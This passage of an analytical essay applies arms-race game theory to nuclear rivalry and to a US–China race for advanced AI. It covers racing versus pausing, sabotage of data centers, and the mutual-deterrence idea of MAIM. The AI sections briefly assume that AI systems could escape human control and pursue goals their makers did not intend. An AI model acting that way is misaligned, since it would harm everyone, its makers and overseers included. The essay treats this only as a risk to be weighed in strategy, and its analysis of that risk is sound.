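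The severity of the dilemma also depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage. Suppose Column spends a dollar on forces that could attack, and Row can restore its safety for 50 cents. Column then needs only 25 cents to answer Row, and the build-up soon stops. If each side instead needs $1.20 to offset a dollar, every reply is bigger than the last. The balance between offense and defense therefore gives a strategic reason for the sizes of Richardson's m and n. Jervis thought Richardson's theory fit the years before 1914 well because governments then wrongly expected short, decisive wars, and this belief drove the race by making them react sharply to each other's budgets.

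Jervis's other variable is whether a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Peaceful states have to arm like aggressors | Arming causes some alarm, but modest forces are enough |
| **Weapons can be told apart** | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression is tempting | Peaceful states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

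Schelling called weapons that can hurt only people "good," and Jervis similarly counts a nuclear force that can only destroy cities as defensive and a shield for cities as offensive. Land-based missiles can serve either purpose, so a rival can't infer much from a government's decision to buy more. But one side's submarine missiles don't threaten the other side's submarines, so each country can decide how many submarines it needs without counting its rival's. In Richardson's terms, this brings m and n close to zero.

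Jervis saw several problems with this argument. A navy has to study how to hunt submarines to know whether its own are safe, and it may also want to hunt them to protect shipping. Leaders may treat the number of warheads as a sign of resolve even when extra warheads have no military use. A government that plans for limited nuclear strikes will also want more than a secure ability to retaliate. Jervis's claim that submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets no longer holds, since the United States later deployed ones that can threaten silos. Submarines still make it easier to separate protection from attack, but less so than in 1978.

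### A small chance of an aggressive rival

If both governments know they are in a stag hunt, it is not obvious why they would fail to cooperate. Jervis thought arms spirals happened partly because the people in them did not understand them. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that rational governments can also end up in a spiral if neither knows how reluctant the other is to pay for weapons.

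In their game, two governments decide at the same time whether to build. If neither does, both get 0. A government that builds pays a cost c, which only it knows, and gains μ if its rival has not built. A government that holds back while its rival builds loses d. If p is the chance that the rival builds, building is better when

c < (1 − p)·μ + p·d

A government whose cost of building weapons is below μ builds them regardless of what it expects its rival to do. Baliga and Sjöström assume that such governments are rare and that all others would prefer mutual restraint.

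For example, let μ be 4 and d be 100, and suppose that a government's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80. The 5 percent of possible governments with a cost below 4 build even if they are certain that their rival will not. A government that faces a 5 percent chance of an armed rival should build if its cost is below 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 100, or 8.8, and 11 percent of possible governments are below that. An 11 percent chance of an armed rival raises the cutoff to 14.6, and 18 percent of possible governments are below that. Repeating the calculation gives 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 percent. Every government builds, although 95 percent of them would have held back if they had been certain that their rival would not build.

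A small chance of an aggressive rival does not by itself make build-up certain. Suppose 5 percent of governments are aggressive and all the others have costs of at least 60. The cutoff again rises to 8.8, but no government has a cost between 4 and 60, so the chain ends there. In general, build-up is certain if, for every cost c, the share of governments with costs below c is at least c/d. Fear spreads from the aggressive governments to the peaceful ones only if there are enough moderately suspicious governments in between. The chain also requires each government to be unsure of the other's cost. If everyone knew one government's true cost and it was high enough, mutual restraint would be possible again.

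### When talks help

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium of this game in which talks work, even though every government wants its rival to hold back and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. Governments with moderately low costs of arming send a hawkish message. Those with the lowest costs send a dovish message insincerely, and those with high costs send one sincerely.

| Messages | What happens next |
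|---|---|
| Both hawkish | Neither builds |
| One hawkish, one dovish | Both build |
| Both dovish | High-cost governments hold back and the lowest-cost ones build |

The moderately tough governments care most about matching their rival, and sending a hawkish message lets them know for certain what the rival will do. It also separates them from the governments that send dovish messages. A peaceful government that receives a dovish message could still be deceived, but fear no longer spreads to it through the moderately tough governments.

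In the example with costs from 0 to 80, 64 percent of governments in equilibrium are sincere doves, 19 percent are insincere doves and 17 percent are hawks. Talks raise the share of cases in which neither side builds from zero to 44 percent. In another 24 percent of cases, one side fools the other and builds alone. If μ were 0.4 instead of 4, so that only 0.5 percent of governments would always build, then in 73 percent of cases neither side would build. As aggressive governments become very rare, the chance of an arms race approaches zero.

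Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the three roles with history. They call Britain a sincere dove when it sought to avoid a naval race with Germany in 1912, and Hitler an insincere dove when he agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British. Ronald Reagan was a hawk who later concluded arms control agreements. These examples illustrate the equilibrium but don't test it, because an analyst can assign the roles after learning how the talks ended. The game also has equilibria in which both sides ignore each other's messages. And if the advantage of arming first is so large that most governments would build against a peaceful rival, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma and talk alone can't help.

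### Do real rivals behave this way?

Researchers have often tested Richardson's equations on Greece and Turkey. Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, report that regression studies had found little evidence of a Richardson-style race between the two countries. They treat the rivalry as a repeated two-by-two game in which each country chooses a high or low share of military spending, and estimate how each choice depends on the previous outcome. This is closer to the theory, but it reduces a whole military budget to two options. Two budgets that rise together are also weak evidence of a race, since both governments may be responding to a third country or to economic growth.

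Other studies have examined whether arms races lead to war. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Wallace fitted curves to the major powers' arms spending to identify races, then checked which serious disputes became wars. In a 1983 reanalysis, Paul Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's index. He objected that it could count one-sided build-ups as races, and that Wallace had split the world wars into many separate cases. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried different combinations of arms race measures and dispute lists. The third row below is one of them.

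| | Disputes with an arms race that became wars | Disputes without one that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's difference is not statistically significant, but with only 13 arms races he could easily have missed a real effect. Sample's difference is significant, and the association remained in the other combinations and without the controversial cases from the world wars. Wallace was probably right about the direction of the association but far off about its size. In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), Sample found that mutual build-ups made escalation more likely in disputes between two major states or two minor ones, but not in disputes between a major and a minor state.

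Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that such tests don't show whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Governments that expect a war have good reason to arm. Sample's 2002 study also found that territorial disputes are much more likely to escalate than others, and such a dispute could plausibly cause both the build-up and the war.

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) reaches a more reassuring result. It tests whether higher military spending predicts later armed conflict, using data on 161 countries over 75 years and adjusting for lasting differences between countries, worldwide trends and earlier conflict. Spending had no significant effect in the short run. A 12 percent increase was associated with a 2 percent lower chance of conflict ten years later, which would lower the average chance from 26 percent to about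 25.5 percent. The chance fell by 3.6 percent in democracies and rose by 0.84 percent in autocracies.

Most of those conflicts were civil wars, and the country-level data showed no clear effect on wars between states. Benmelech and Monteiro therefore also looked at pairs of countries. An 11 percent rise in a pair's combined spending was associated with a 5.3 percent lower chance of conflict ten years later, but only when they counted indirect conflicts, such as one country supporting the other's enemies. They found no significant effect on direct conflict. This is not really a test of arms races, because the pair data cover just 61 conflicts and combined spending can rise when only one country arms.

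Benmelech and Monteiro reasonably argue that their estimates probably understate deterrence, since countries arm when they expect to fight. But a country that grows richer may both spend more on its military and become less likely to fight, which would make the estimates overstate deterrence.

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Wallace, Diehl and Sample examined what happened after a dispute began, while Benmelech and Monteiro also included peaceful years. Arming could make disputes rarer but make the remaining ones more likely to become wars. Researchers could check this by following the same rivals from before the build-up through any later disputes, though there are very few nuclear rivals to study. Most of the evidence comes from countries that, unlike two states with secure second-strike forces, could hope to win the war they were arming for.

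## Games of the race for advanced AI

Analysts who apply nuclear games to AI have to add the risk of an accident that neither side can escape by staying out of the race. Missiles do no harm in their silos, so a government that builds them mainly has to worry about how its rival will react, but an advanced AI system might harm everyone, including its makers, even if nobody meant to use it as a weapon.

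In most of these models, the players are the United States and China. They are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, or superintelligence, which would be vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Restraint means pausing or going slowly enough to do careful safety work, and defection means racing.

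### What changes from the nuclear games

Losing the AI race might leave a country unable to retaliate, whereas falling behind in missiles usually does not. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that advanced AI could locate submarines or mobile launchers, or produce a missile defense that stops any retaliation. Losing the race would then weaken a country much as a successful disarming strike would, even if no one attacked it.

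Such a prize is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may be impossible.

Both sides face the danger that people lose control of an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Nuclear war would also be terrible for both sides, but a government can at least choose not to start one, whereas choosing not to build dangerous AI does not protect it from an accident with its rival's system.

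The first formal model of this problem was *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Competing teams decide how much safety to give up for speed, and the chance of disaster depends on how much the winner gave up. Teams take more risks when they are more hostile to each other, and also when they know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a clearer reason to cut corners than one that may already be winning. The model assumes that a disaster is no worse than total defeat by an enemy, and later models without this assumption produced quite different results.

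Sarah Kreps argues in her paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster AGI development could improve strategic stability. In most of the formal models, by contrast, speed is a source of danger.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma with a shared risk

The arms-building game from the previous section has payoffs of T = 3 for racing alone, R = 2 for joint restraint, P = 1 for joint racing and S = 0 for pausing alone. This version adds a possible catastrophe that would lower each country's payoff by 20. The chance of catastrophe is zero if both pause, 10 percent if one races and 12 percent if both do. Each country therefore loses 2 on average when one races and 2.4 when both do.

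| | Column pauses | Column races |
|---|---|---|
| **Row pauses** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **Row races** | 1, −2 | −1.4, −1.4 |

If Column pauses, Row now does better by pausing too, with a payoff of 2 rather than 1. If Column races, Row still does better by racing, with a payoff of −1.4 rather than −2. The Prisoner's Dilemma has become a stag hunt, and Row should pause if it thinks there is more than a 37.5 percent chance that Column will.

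For the general rule, keep T, R, P and S as they were before subtracting the risk. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, p₁ its probability if one country races and p₂ its probability if both do. Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses when

L·p₁ > T − R

and the best reply to a rival that races when

L·(p₂ − p₁) > P − S

If both conditions hold, pausing is best whatever the rival does. With the payoffs above and L = 20, there are four possible games.

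| | Second racer adds less than 5 points of risk | Second racer adds more than 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| **One racer brings less than 5% risk** | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
| **One racer brings more than 5% risk** | Stag hunt | Pausing is always best |

With risks of 10 and 12 percent, the game becomes a stag hunt once L exceeds 10, but L must exceed 50 before pausing is best whatever the rival does. The second threshold is higher because a country whose rival is determined to race can avoid only the 2 points of risk that its own racing would add. If the risks were 30 and 32 percent and L were still 20, a government that expected its rival to race would race too, even though it thought the race had almost a one-in-three chance of ending in catastrophe.

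Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If Column thinks the risk is close to zero, it will race whatever Row does. Even if Row is convinced that the true risks are 10 and 12 percent, its best reply is to race if it expects Column to do so.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a similar threshold from the chances of winning. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Any acceleration costs both countries c, which represents the shared risk. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays when

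(0.5 − x)·(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 percent. Accelerating is then worth an extra 2, so the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if c is below 2. If c is above 2, they are in a coordination game, where mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, but mutual caution is better for both countries.

Increasing the cost c never makes caution the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because one accelerating country already brings the full cost and a second adds nothing. This is the same as setting p₁ equal to p₂ in the invented matrix. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

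They also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, with some benefits from ordinary AI along the way. Suppose c is only 1, so accelerating has a net advantage of 1 if AGI arrives in the current round. If there is a 90 percent chance that it won't, the countries can sustain caution as long as it brings each of them at least 0.11 more in ordinary benefits per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, caution must bring at least 1 more. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. Caution also may not bring larger ordinary benefits at all, since a country that moves faster may well have better products to sell in the meantime.

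In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −C. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that pauses and wins has none. Their formulas give the following thresholds.

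| State deciding | Pauses if rival pauses and C is above | Pauses if rival races and C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, winner takes all, more technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning | Any level | 1.0 |
| Laggard with a 10% chance of winning | 3.7 | 16.8 |

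The chances in the last two rows apply when both states make the same choice. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, the game is a stag hunt if C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Both race if C is lower and pause if it is higher. Unequal rivals can end up in what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If C is 2, the leader in the table pauses because it would probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up.

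These thresholds look low. A government that thinks human extinction is ten times as bad as winning is good should pause even if an equal rival races. But the result depends on the government accepting the 15 percent figure, which comes from surveys of researchers. If it thought racing gave the same boost in speed with only a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 would rise to about 38 and 171. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, polls and government safety institutes as evidence that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. Much of this evidence shows that people think a catastrophe is possible, but not how a particular government would weigh one against victory.

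Pausing also gives up little in this model. If both states pause, one of them still safely develops superintelligence, and equal rivals still have equal chances of being first. A permanent ban would remove the chance to develop it, and a pause that let a third country catch up would put that chance at risk.

### When the catastrophe drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. The race is already under way, and each player decides whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do it. Deployment costs I and has a probability π of being safe. A safe system is worth V to the player that deploys it, and an unsafe one costs both players D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

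Deploying first: π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)·D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. A player therefore prefers to deploy first whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. To come out ahead overall, it needs V above (I + (1 − π)·D)/π. If I is 10 and π is 50 percent, the first threshold is 20 and the second is 20 + D.

| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Value above which a player deploys to avoid losing | Value above which deployment is worthwhile in itself |
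|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |

Tan calls the gap between the last two columns the "suicide region." There, players deploy a system even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed one. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

A player can become more willing to deploy if it believes its rival's system is less likely to be safe than its own. If it gives its own system a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's a 45 percent chance, the threshold for deploying falls from 20 to 10 when D is 100, and to zero when D is 200. Both sides may believe that their own system is the safer one. Tan therefore expects that a "warning shot," a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

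One way to change the payoffs is to make whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large sum posted in advance. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be 2D, twice the loss from global ruin, to align each player's interests with those of both players together, and concedes that nobody could post that much. Smaller deposits would still help. The other way is to share the prize. In the example with D = 100, the loser would need about 45 percent of it. Inspections could calm the race while AGI was far off, but near the end they might cause a sprint by showing a laggard that it was about to lose.

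Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff. If fear of retaliation keeps a rival from attacking a state that waits, waiting is worth about 0, and the cost of nuclear war no longer cancels out. The last column of the table gives the resulting threshold for a first strike, where π is the chance that the strike succeeds. A more destructive war therefore makes both sides more cautious.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, also compares the race with a nuclear first strike but argues that, under plausible assumptions, the two have the same structure. In its nuclear matrix, each side gets 0 if neither strikes and −4 if both do. If only one strikes, it gets −2 and the other gets −5. This is a stag hunt, and with these payoffs a side should hold back unless it thinks the chance that the other will strike is above two thirds.

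The two comparisons conflict because they assume different things about a rival that sees the other side wait. In the forum post, it may wait too. In Tan's model, it deploys. Let g be the probability that the rival deploys if a player waits. The threshold in Tan's example becomes

V = (I + (1 − g)·(1 − π)·D) / π

If the rival is certain to go ahead (g is 100 percent), the threshold is 20 and the harm from a catastrophe, D, has no effect on it. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival would hold back (g is 90 percent), D does affect the threshold, which rises to 120 when D is 1,000.

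### Why the models disagree

Tan attributes the difference from Abraham and colleagues' model to timing. Countries in that model choose before the race begins, when mutual restraint is still possible, whereas Tan's players choose near the end, when each assumes the other will accelerate. This explanation is correct, but timing matters only because it changes what each side expects to get by waiting.

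*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) leaves safety out of the payoff entirely. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a rivalry coefficient times the rival's capability. Suppose that racing produces 10 units of capability, pausing produces 6 and the coefficient is 1. A country that races alone gets 4, one that pauses alone gets −4, and both get 0 if they make the same choice. Racing is better whatever the rival does, but only because the formula leaves out the harm an accident would do.

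| Model | What a government gets by pausing while its rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | A military disadvantage, with accidents left out | Racing is always best |
| Tan | Certain defeat or catastrophe, with no reduction in risk | The size of the catastrophe doesn't matter |
| Abraham and colleagues | A smaller chance of winning, with no reduction in risk | Restraint needs trust, however large the risk |
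| Roussel and colleagues | A smaller chance of winning and slightly less risk | A bad enough catastrophe makes pausing best |

The last row shows a slight reduction because a state that pauses against an equal rival still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and a careful winner causes no catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is therefore about 12 percent with one racer and 15 percent with two. This difference of less than 3 points is enough to produce a result that is impossible in the other three models. Nobody has good evidence of how large the difference is in reality. It would be large if accidents were independent and each project could cause one, and close to zero if a single reckless project made disaster nearly certain.

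The value of winning is just as uncertain. A Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report (2026) argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the winner may not get a decisive advantage and that racing is therefore in nobody's interest. Patell and Guest add that the winner would need to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a tolerable level, which would require meeting many demanding technical conditions at once. The earlier exchange calculations showed how hard it is to reduce that harm when submarines are at sea.

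Lowering the prize greatly reduces the risk needed to make restraint the best reply to restraint. If racing alone were worth 2.2 in the invented matrix instead of 3, the required risk from a single racer would fall from 5 percent to 1 percent. If the prize were decisive, with T at 10 and S at −10, it would rise to 40 percent. Calling the race a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore mostly amounts to claiming that winning brings dominance and that accidents are unlikely.

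### From racing to sabotage

Countries can also try to slow each other down. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China, then adds new features to it. In the basic game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other.

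| Addition to the game | Effect |
|---|---|
| Destabilizing "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs | More competition and instability |
| Repeated play | More competition and instability |
| The option of a preemptive strike | More competition and instability |
| Cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment or proliferation | Conditions for cooperation could appear |

The invented matrix shows why wonder weapons would have this effect. If T rises to 10 and S falls to −10 while the risks stay at 10 and 12 percent, the loss from a catastrophe must exceed 80, up from 10, for restraint to be the best reply to restraint. It must exceed 550, up from 50, for pausing to be best whatever the rival does.

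Root finds that repeating the game may not sustain restraint, which is more surprising because repetition can sustain it in arms building. Restraint lasts only if a country can punish cheating later. With the original payoffs, it survives if governments value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If T is 10, they have to value it at least 89 percent as much. No amount of patience helps if the cheater's breakthrough leaves its rival unable to respond. Abraham and colleagues get a more hopeful result from repetition because countries in their model keep earning ordinary benefits until AGI arrives.

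Ellsberg's critical risk also applies to a preemptive strike on a rival's AI program, where the feared event is an AI breakthrough instead of a nuclear attack. Suppose the country that is behind has a payoff of 0 from peace, −30 from attacking the leader's AI program and −100 from being dominated. It should attack if it thinks it would otherwise have more than a 30 percent chance of being dominated. If an attack would probably lead to nuclear war and had a payoff of −80, the threshold would be 80 percent.

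The fraction is the same as in the nuclear case, but a government watching a rival's data centers may have months to negotiate, spy or catch up, rather than the minutes a missile warning allows. Radar can eventually confirm that missiles are coming, but no sensor can confirm that a computer program will one day produce a decisive weapon or that its owner would use it. If the country that is behind attacked, its rival would also still have a full nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, although China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

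### Promising not to use a lead

A leading country could reduce the danger of a preventive attack by convincing others that it would not use its advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. In their game, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a costly signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

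Suppose each side would lose 30 in a preventive war, and exploiting the advantage is worth 200 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The leader might try to prove its good intentions by giving something up. A restrained leader would give up as much as 30 to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 230, because avoiding the war also lets it dominate later. An aggressive leader would match any sacrifice a restrained leader is willing to make, so the sacrifice can't prove that the leader is restrained.

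A penalty imposed on the leader only if it breaks its promise can make the promise credible. If the penalty is above 200, even an aggressive leader prefers to keep its word, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of leader it faces. Breaking a public promise carries such a penalty because it damages a country's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, since a country that dominated the world might not care much what others thought of it.

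Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or install a mechanism that disables key assets after an American first strike. They call these ideas speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today.

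Advanced AI makes all such promises harder to believe because it may change how much the penalty matters. A deposit that seems enormous now could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Leaders also change, and no signal sent today can show who will be in office in ten years. Suppose that the rival would lose 100 by being dominated. It should attack if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that a restrained leader will turn aggressive before the advantage arrives. This threshold is Ellsberg's fraction again.

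The case for reassurance is stronger when the rival is uncertain about the threat. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 40 percent chance that it would then abuse its position. The combined risk is 10 percent, which is already below 30 percent, and modest reassurance might be enough to keep it there.

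### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will rely on threats instead of trust. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. No state makes the attempt because each expects this response. Sabotage could start with spying and secret tampering with AI training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, missile strikes on them, and finally attacks on other targets.

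*Superintelligence Strategy* presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) both as a description of the current situation and as a system that governments should maintain. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates these claims, because governments could try to build such a system even if it doesn't exist yet. The system would be stable only if several conditions held.

| Condition | What Hendrycks and colleagues propose | Difficulty |
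|---|---|---|
| Each side can see the other's projects | Spying, inspections and AI inspectors that reveal only whether a site complies | A state also has to rule out secret data centers |
| Each side can disrupt them | More cyberattack options and agreements not to fortify data centers | A damaged project can recover |
| Both know what would provoke sabotage | A clear escalation ladder and a distinction between dangerous projects and ordinary services | The same chips can run both, and progress may be gradual |
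| Sabotage doesn't grow into a wider war | Data centers far from cities and a preference for cyberattacks | The victim decides how to respond |

Michael Mazarr makes the most direct objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he writes that the basic threat "just isn't credible" because neither side has the non-nuclear strike capability it would need. He had earlier criticized the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

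The critical-risk calculation can be extended to attacks that may fail. Such an attack is worthwhile if the loss from launching it is less than the loss from being dominated, multiplied by the chance of being dominated and by the chance that the attack works. In this invented example, the loss from being dominated is again 100.

| Form of sabotage | Expected cost | Chance that it works | Worthwhile if the chance of being dominated is above |
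|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tampering | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Open cyberattack | 10 | 40% | 25% |
| Missile strike on data centers | 56 | 80% | 70% |

The leader can readily believe that a rival would secretly tamper with its project, but tampering is the form of sabotage least likely to stop it. The leader has more reason to fear a missile strike, but a rival would order one only if it were already fairly sure of being dominated. When sabotage has few drawbacks for the attacker, a government would also be willing to use it on weak evidence against a harmless project.

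Hendrycks and colleagues answer that sabotage is much easier than defense. An underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it. Training an AI model is also unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. That can weaken deterrence, however, because a state that doesn't know it has been attacked may blame a software bug and carry on, learning nothing about what its rival will tolerate.

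Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. A nuclear power that can retaliate after an attack can wait until the attack has happened. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the harm occurs, based on an estimate of what a rival's project might become. Its position is more like that of Ellsberg's government deciding whether to strike first. If its intelligence is poor or its deadline seems close, it faces the same pressure to act too soon that arms controllers tried to remove from the nuclear balance.

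Even a believable threat of sabotage might not stop the leader. In the chain of steps IAPS sets out, China, to avoid being disempowered, would sabotage the American project, and the United States would then back down to avoid a world war. If China were 70 percent likely to attempt sabotage, and the United States were then 70 percent likely to back down, both would happen only about half the time. The United States might instead hide its project, retaliate or hurry to finish before the next attack.

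In a later defense of deterrence, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." Patell and Guest quote this line and object that it overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. MAIM also requires some cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. Each government would have to leave its most valuable AI projects open to attack and trust the others to attack only the dangerous ones.

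## How the models fare against the nuclear record

John von Neumann, a co-founder of game theory, argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union, saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Shortly before he died in 1957, he told a friend he was certain that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. That prediction, probably the clearest anyone has drawn from a nuclear game, has not come true.

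### The preventive war that never came

In *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, the economist Alexander Field (2014) reconstructs the case for a first strike. If the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union was a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, striking first was each side's dominant strategy. Many people in Washington reached the same conclusion without the mathematics. In 1953 a committee under a retired Air Force general, James Doolittle, recommended giving the Soviets two years to come to terms or face nuclear war. In 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider "deliberately precipitating war." President Eisenhower rejected both ideas. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, when American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only four working intercontinental missiles, President Kennedy considered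 but did not use a first-strike plan by his adviser Carl Kaysen.

Field concludes that deterrence worked because leaders were not the purely self-interested, calculating actors that the theory assumes. His example is a submarine commander ordered to retaliate after New York, Chicago and Los Angeles have been destroyed. Killing thirty million Russians would bring nobody back, so a coldly rational commander would not fire. A rational enemy would know this and would not be deterred. Field thinks each side feared the other would retaliate anyway, out of anger or duty, and that a partly biological inhibition also kept leaders from striking first.

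He is more convincing about retaliation than about restraint. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, attacking a peaceful rival has to be better than peace. Suppose disarming the rival is worth 10, peace is worth 0 and suffering retaliation is worth −100. Attacking is then better than peace only if the chance of retaliation is below 10/110, or about 9 percent. Kaysen's plan came nowhere near that level of safety. Kaysen expected the Soviets to be able to hit back, estimated that five to thirteen million Americans might die, and warned that a few large weapons could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago. A president who cared only about American lives could have rejected the plan even if he had no inhibition about striking first. But the fear of retaliation that made the plan unattractive depended on Soviet officers retaliating even though it would gain them nothing.

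The simplest explanation for the absence of war is that the two countries were playing a different game, a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint was an equilibrium. Schelling similarly described the non-use of nuclear weapons as a convention that the players had coordinated on. Field objects that a Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the players had nothing to coordinate on. But that assumes the payoffs were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is the point in dispute.

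Repeated-game models explain less, because repetition sustains restraint only if cheaters are punished later, and a country that has just lost its forces can't punish anyone. If the country can still retaliate, the attacker already has a reason to hold back, even in a game played once. Field makes the related point that the first defection might well end the game.

Norms are harder to assess because fear and inhibition usually lead to the same behavior. The best evidence for an inhibition should come from the years before 1949, when the Soviets had no bomb and American leaders still did not attack. But fear could also explain that restraint, because the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet army could have advanced into Western Europe. Field also cites war games that Schelling ran at Camp David in September 1961, in which he could not provoke either team into using nuclear weapons.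 The players may have felt a taboo or expected nuclear use to go badly for them.

The remaining explanation is luck, and the case that people cite most often for it is Cuba.

### The Cuban missile crisis as a game

*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 as a game of Chicken played over thirteen days. On each day, Kennedy and Khrushchev each decide whether to concede or defy. If only one concedes, the crisis ends, and he gets a payoff of −1 while the other gets 1. If both concede, it ends and each gets 0. If both defy, nuclear war may break out that day, with a probability that rises as the crisis goes on. A leader's payoff from war is −C. Each leader knows his own C but not the other's, which he believes is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10.

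The leaders who dread war most concede first, so each day of defiance is evidence that the opponent is tough. Dixit and colleagues solve the game backward from the last day, when war is certain if neither side concedes. Let q be the chance that the opponent concedes on that day. A leader should concede if

C > 1 + q / (1 − q)

If dread of war measures up to 1.8 among the leaders still in the game on the last day, the cutoff for conceding is the square root of 1.8, or about 1.34. Only about a quarter of these leaders would dread war enough to concede.

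Dixit and colleagues set the daily risk of war at 1 percent at the start of the crisis, used Kennedy's own estimate of 20 percent or more for the middle, and raised the figure sharply for the last Friday and Saturday. The cumulative risk was about 60 percent if nobody ended the crisis early. In the model, a leader still holding out on October 22 has a C below about 4.3, and fewer than one in five randomly chosen pairs of leaders would both be that tough. The risk of war, judged before the crisis began, was therefore much lower than 60 percent.

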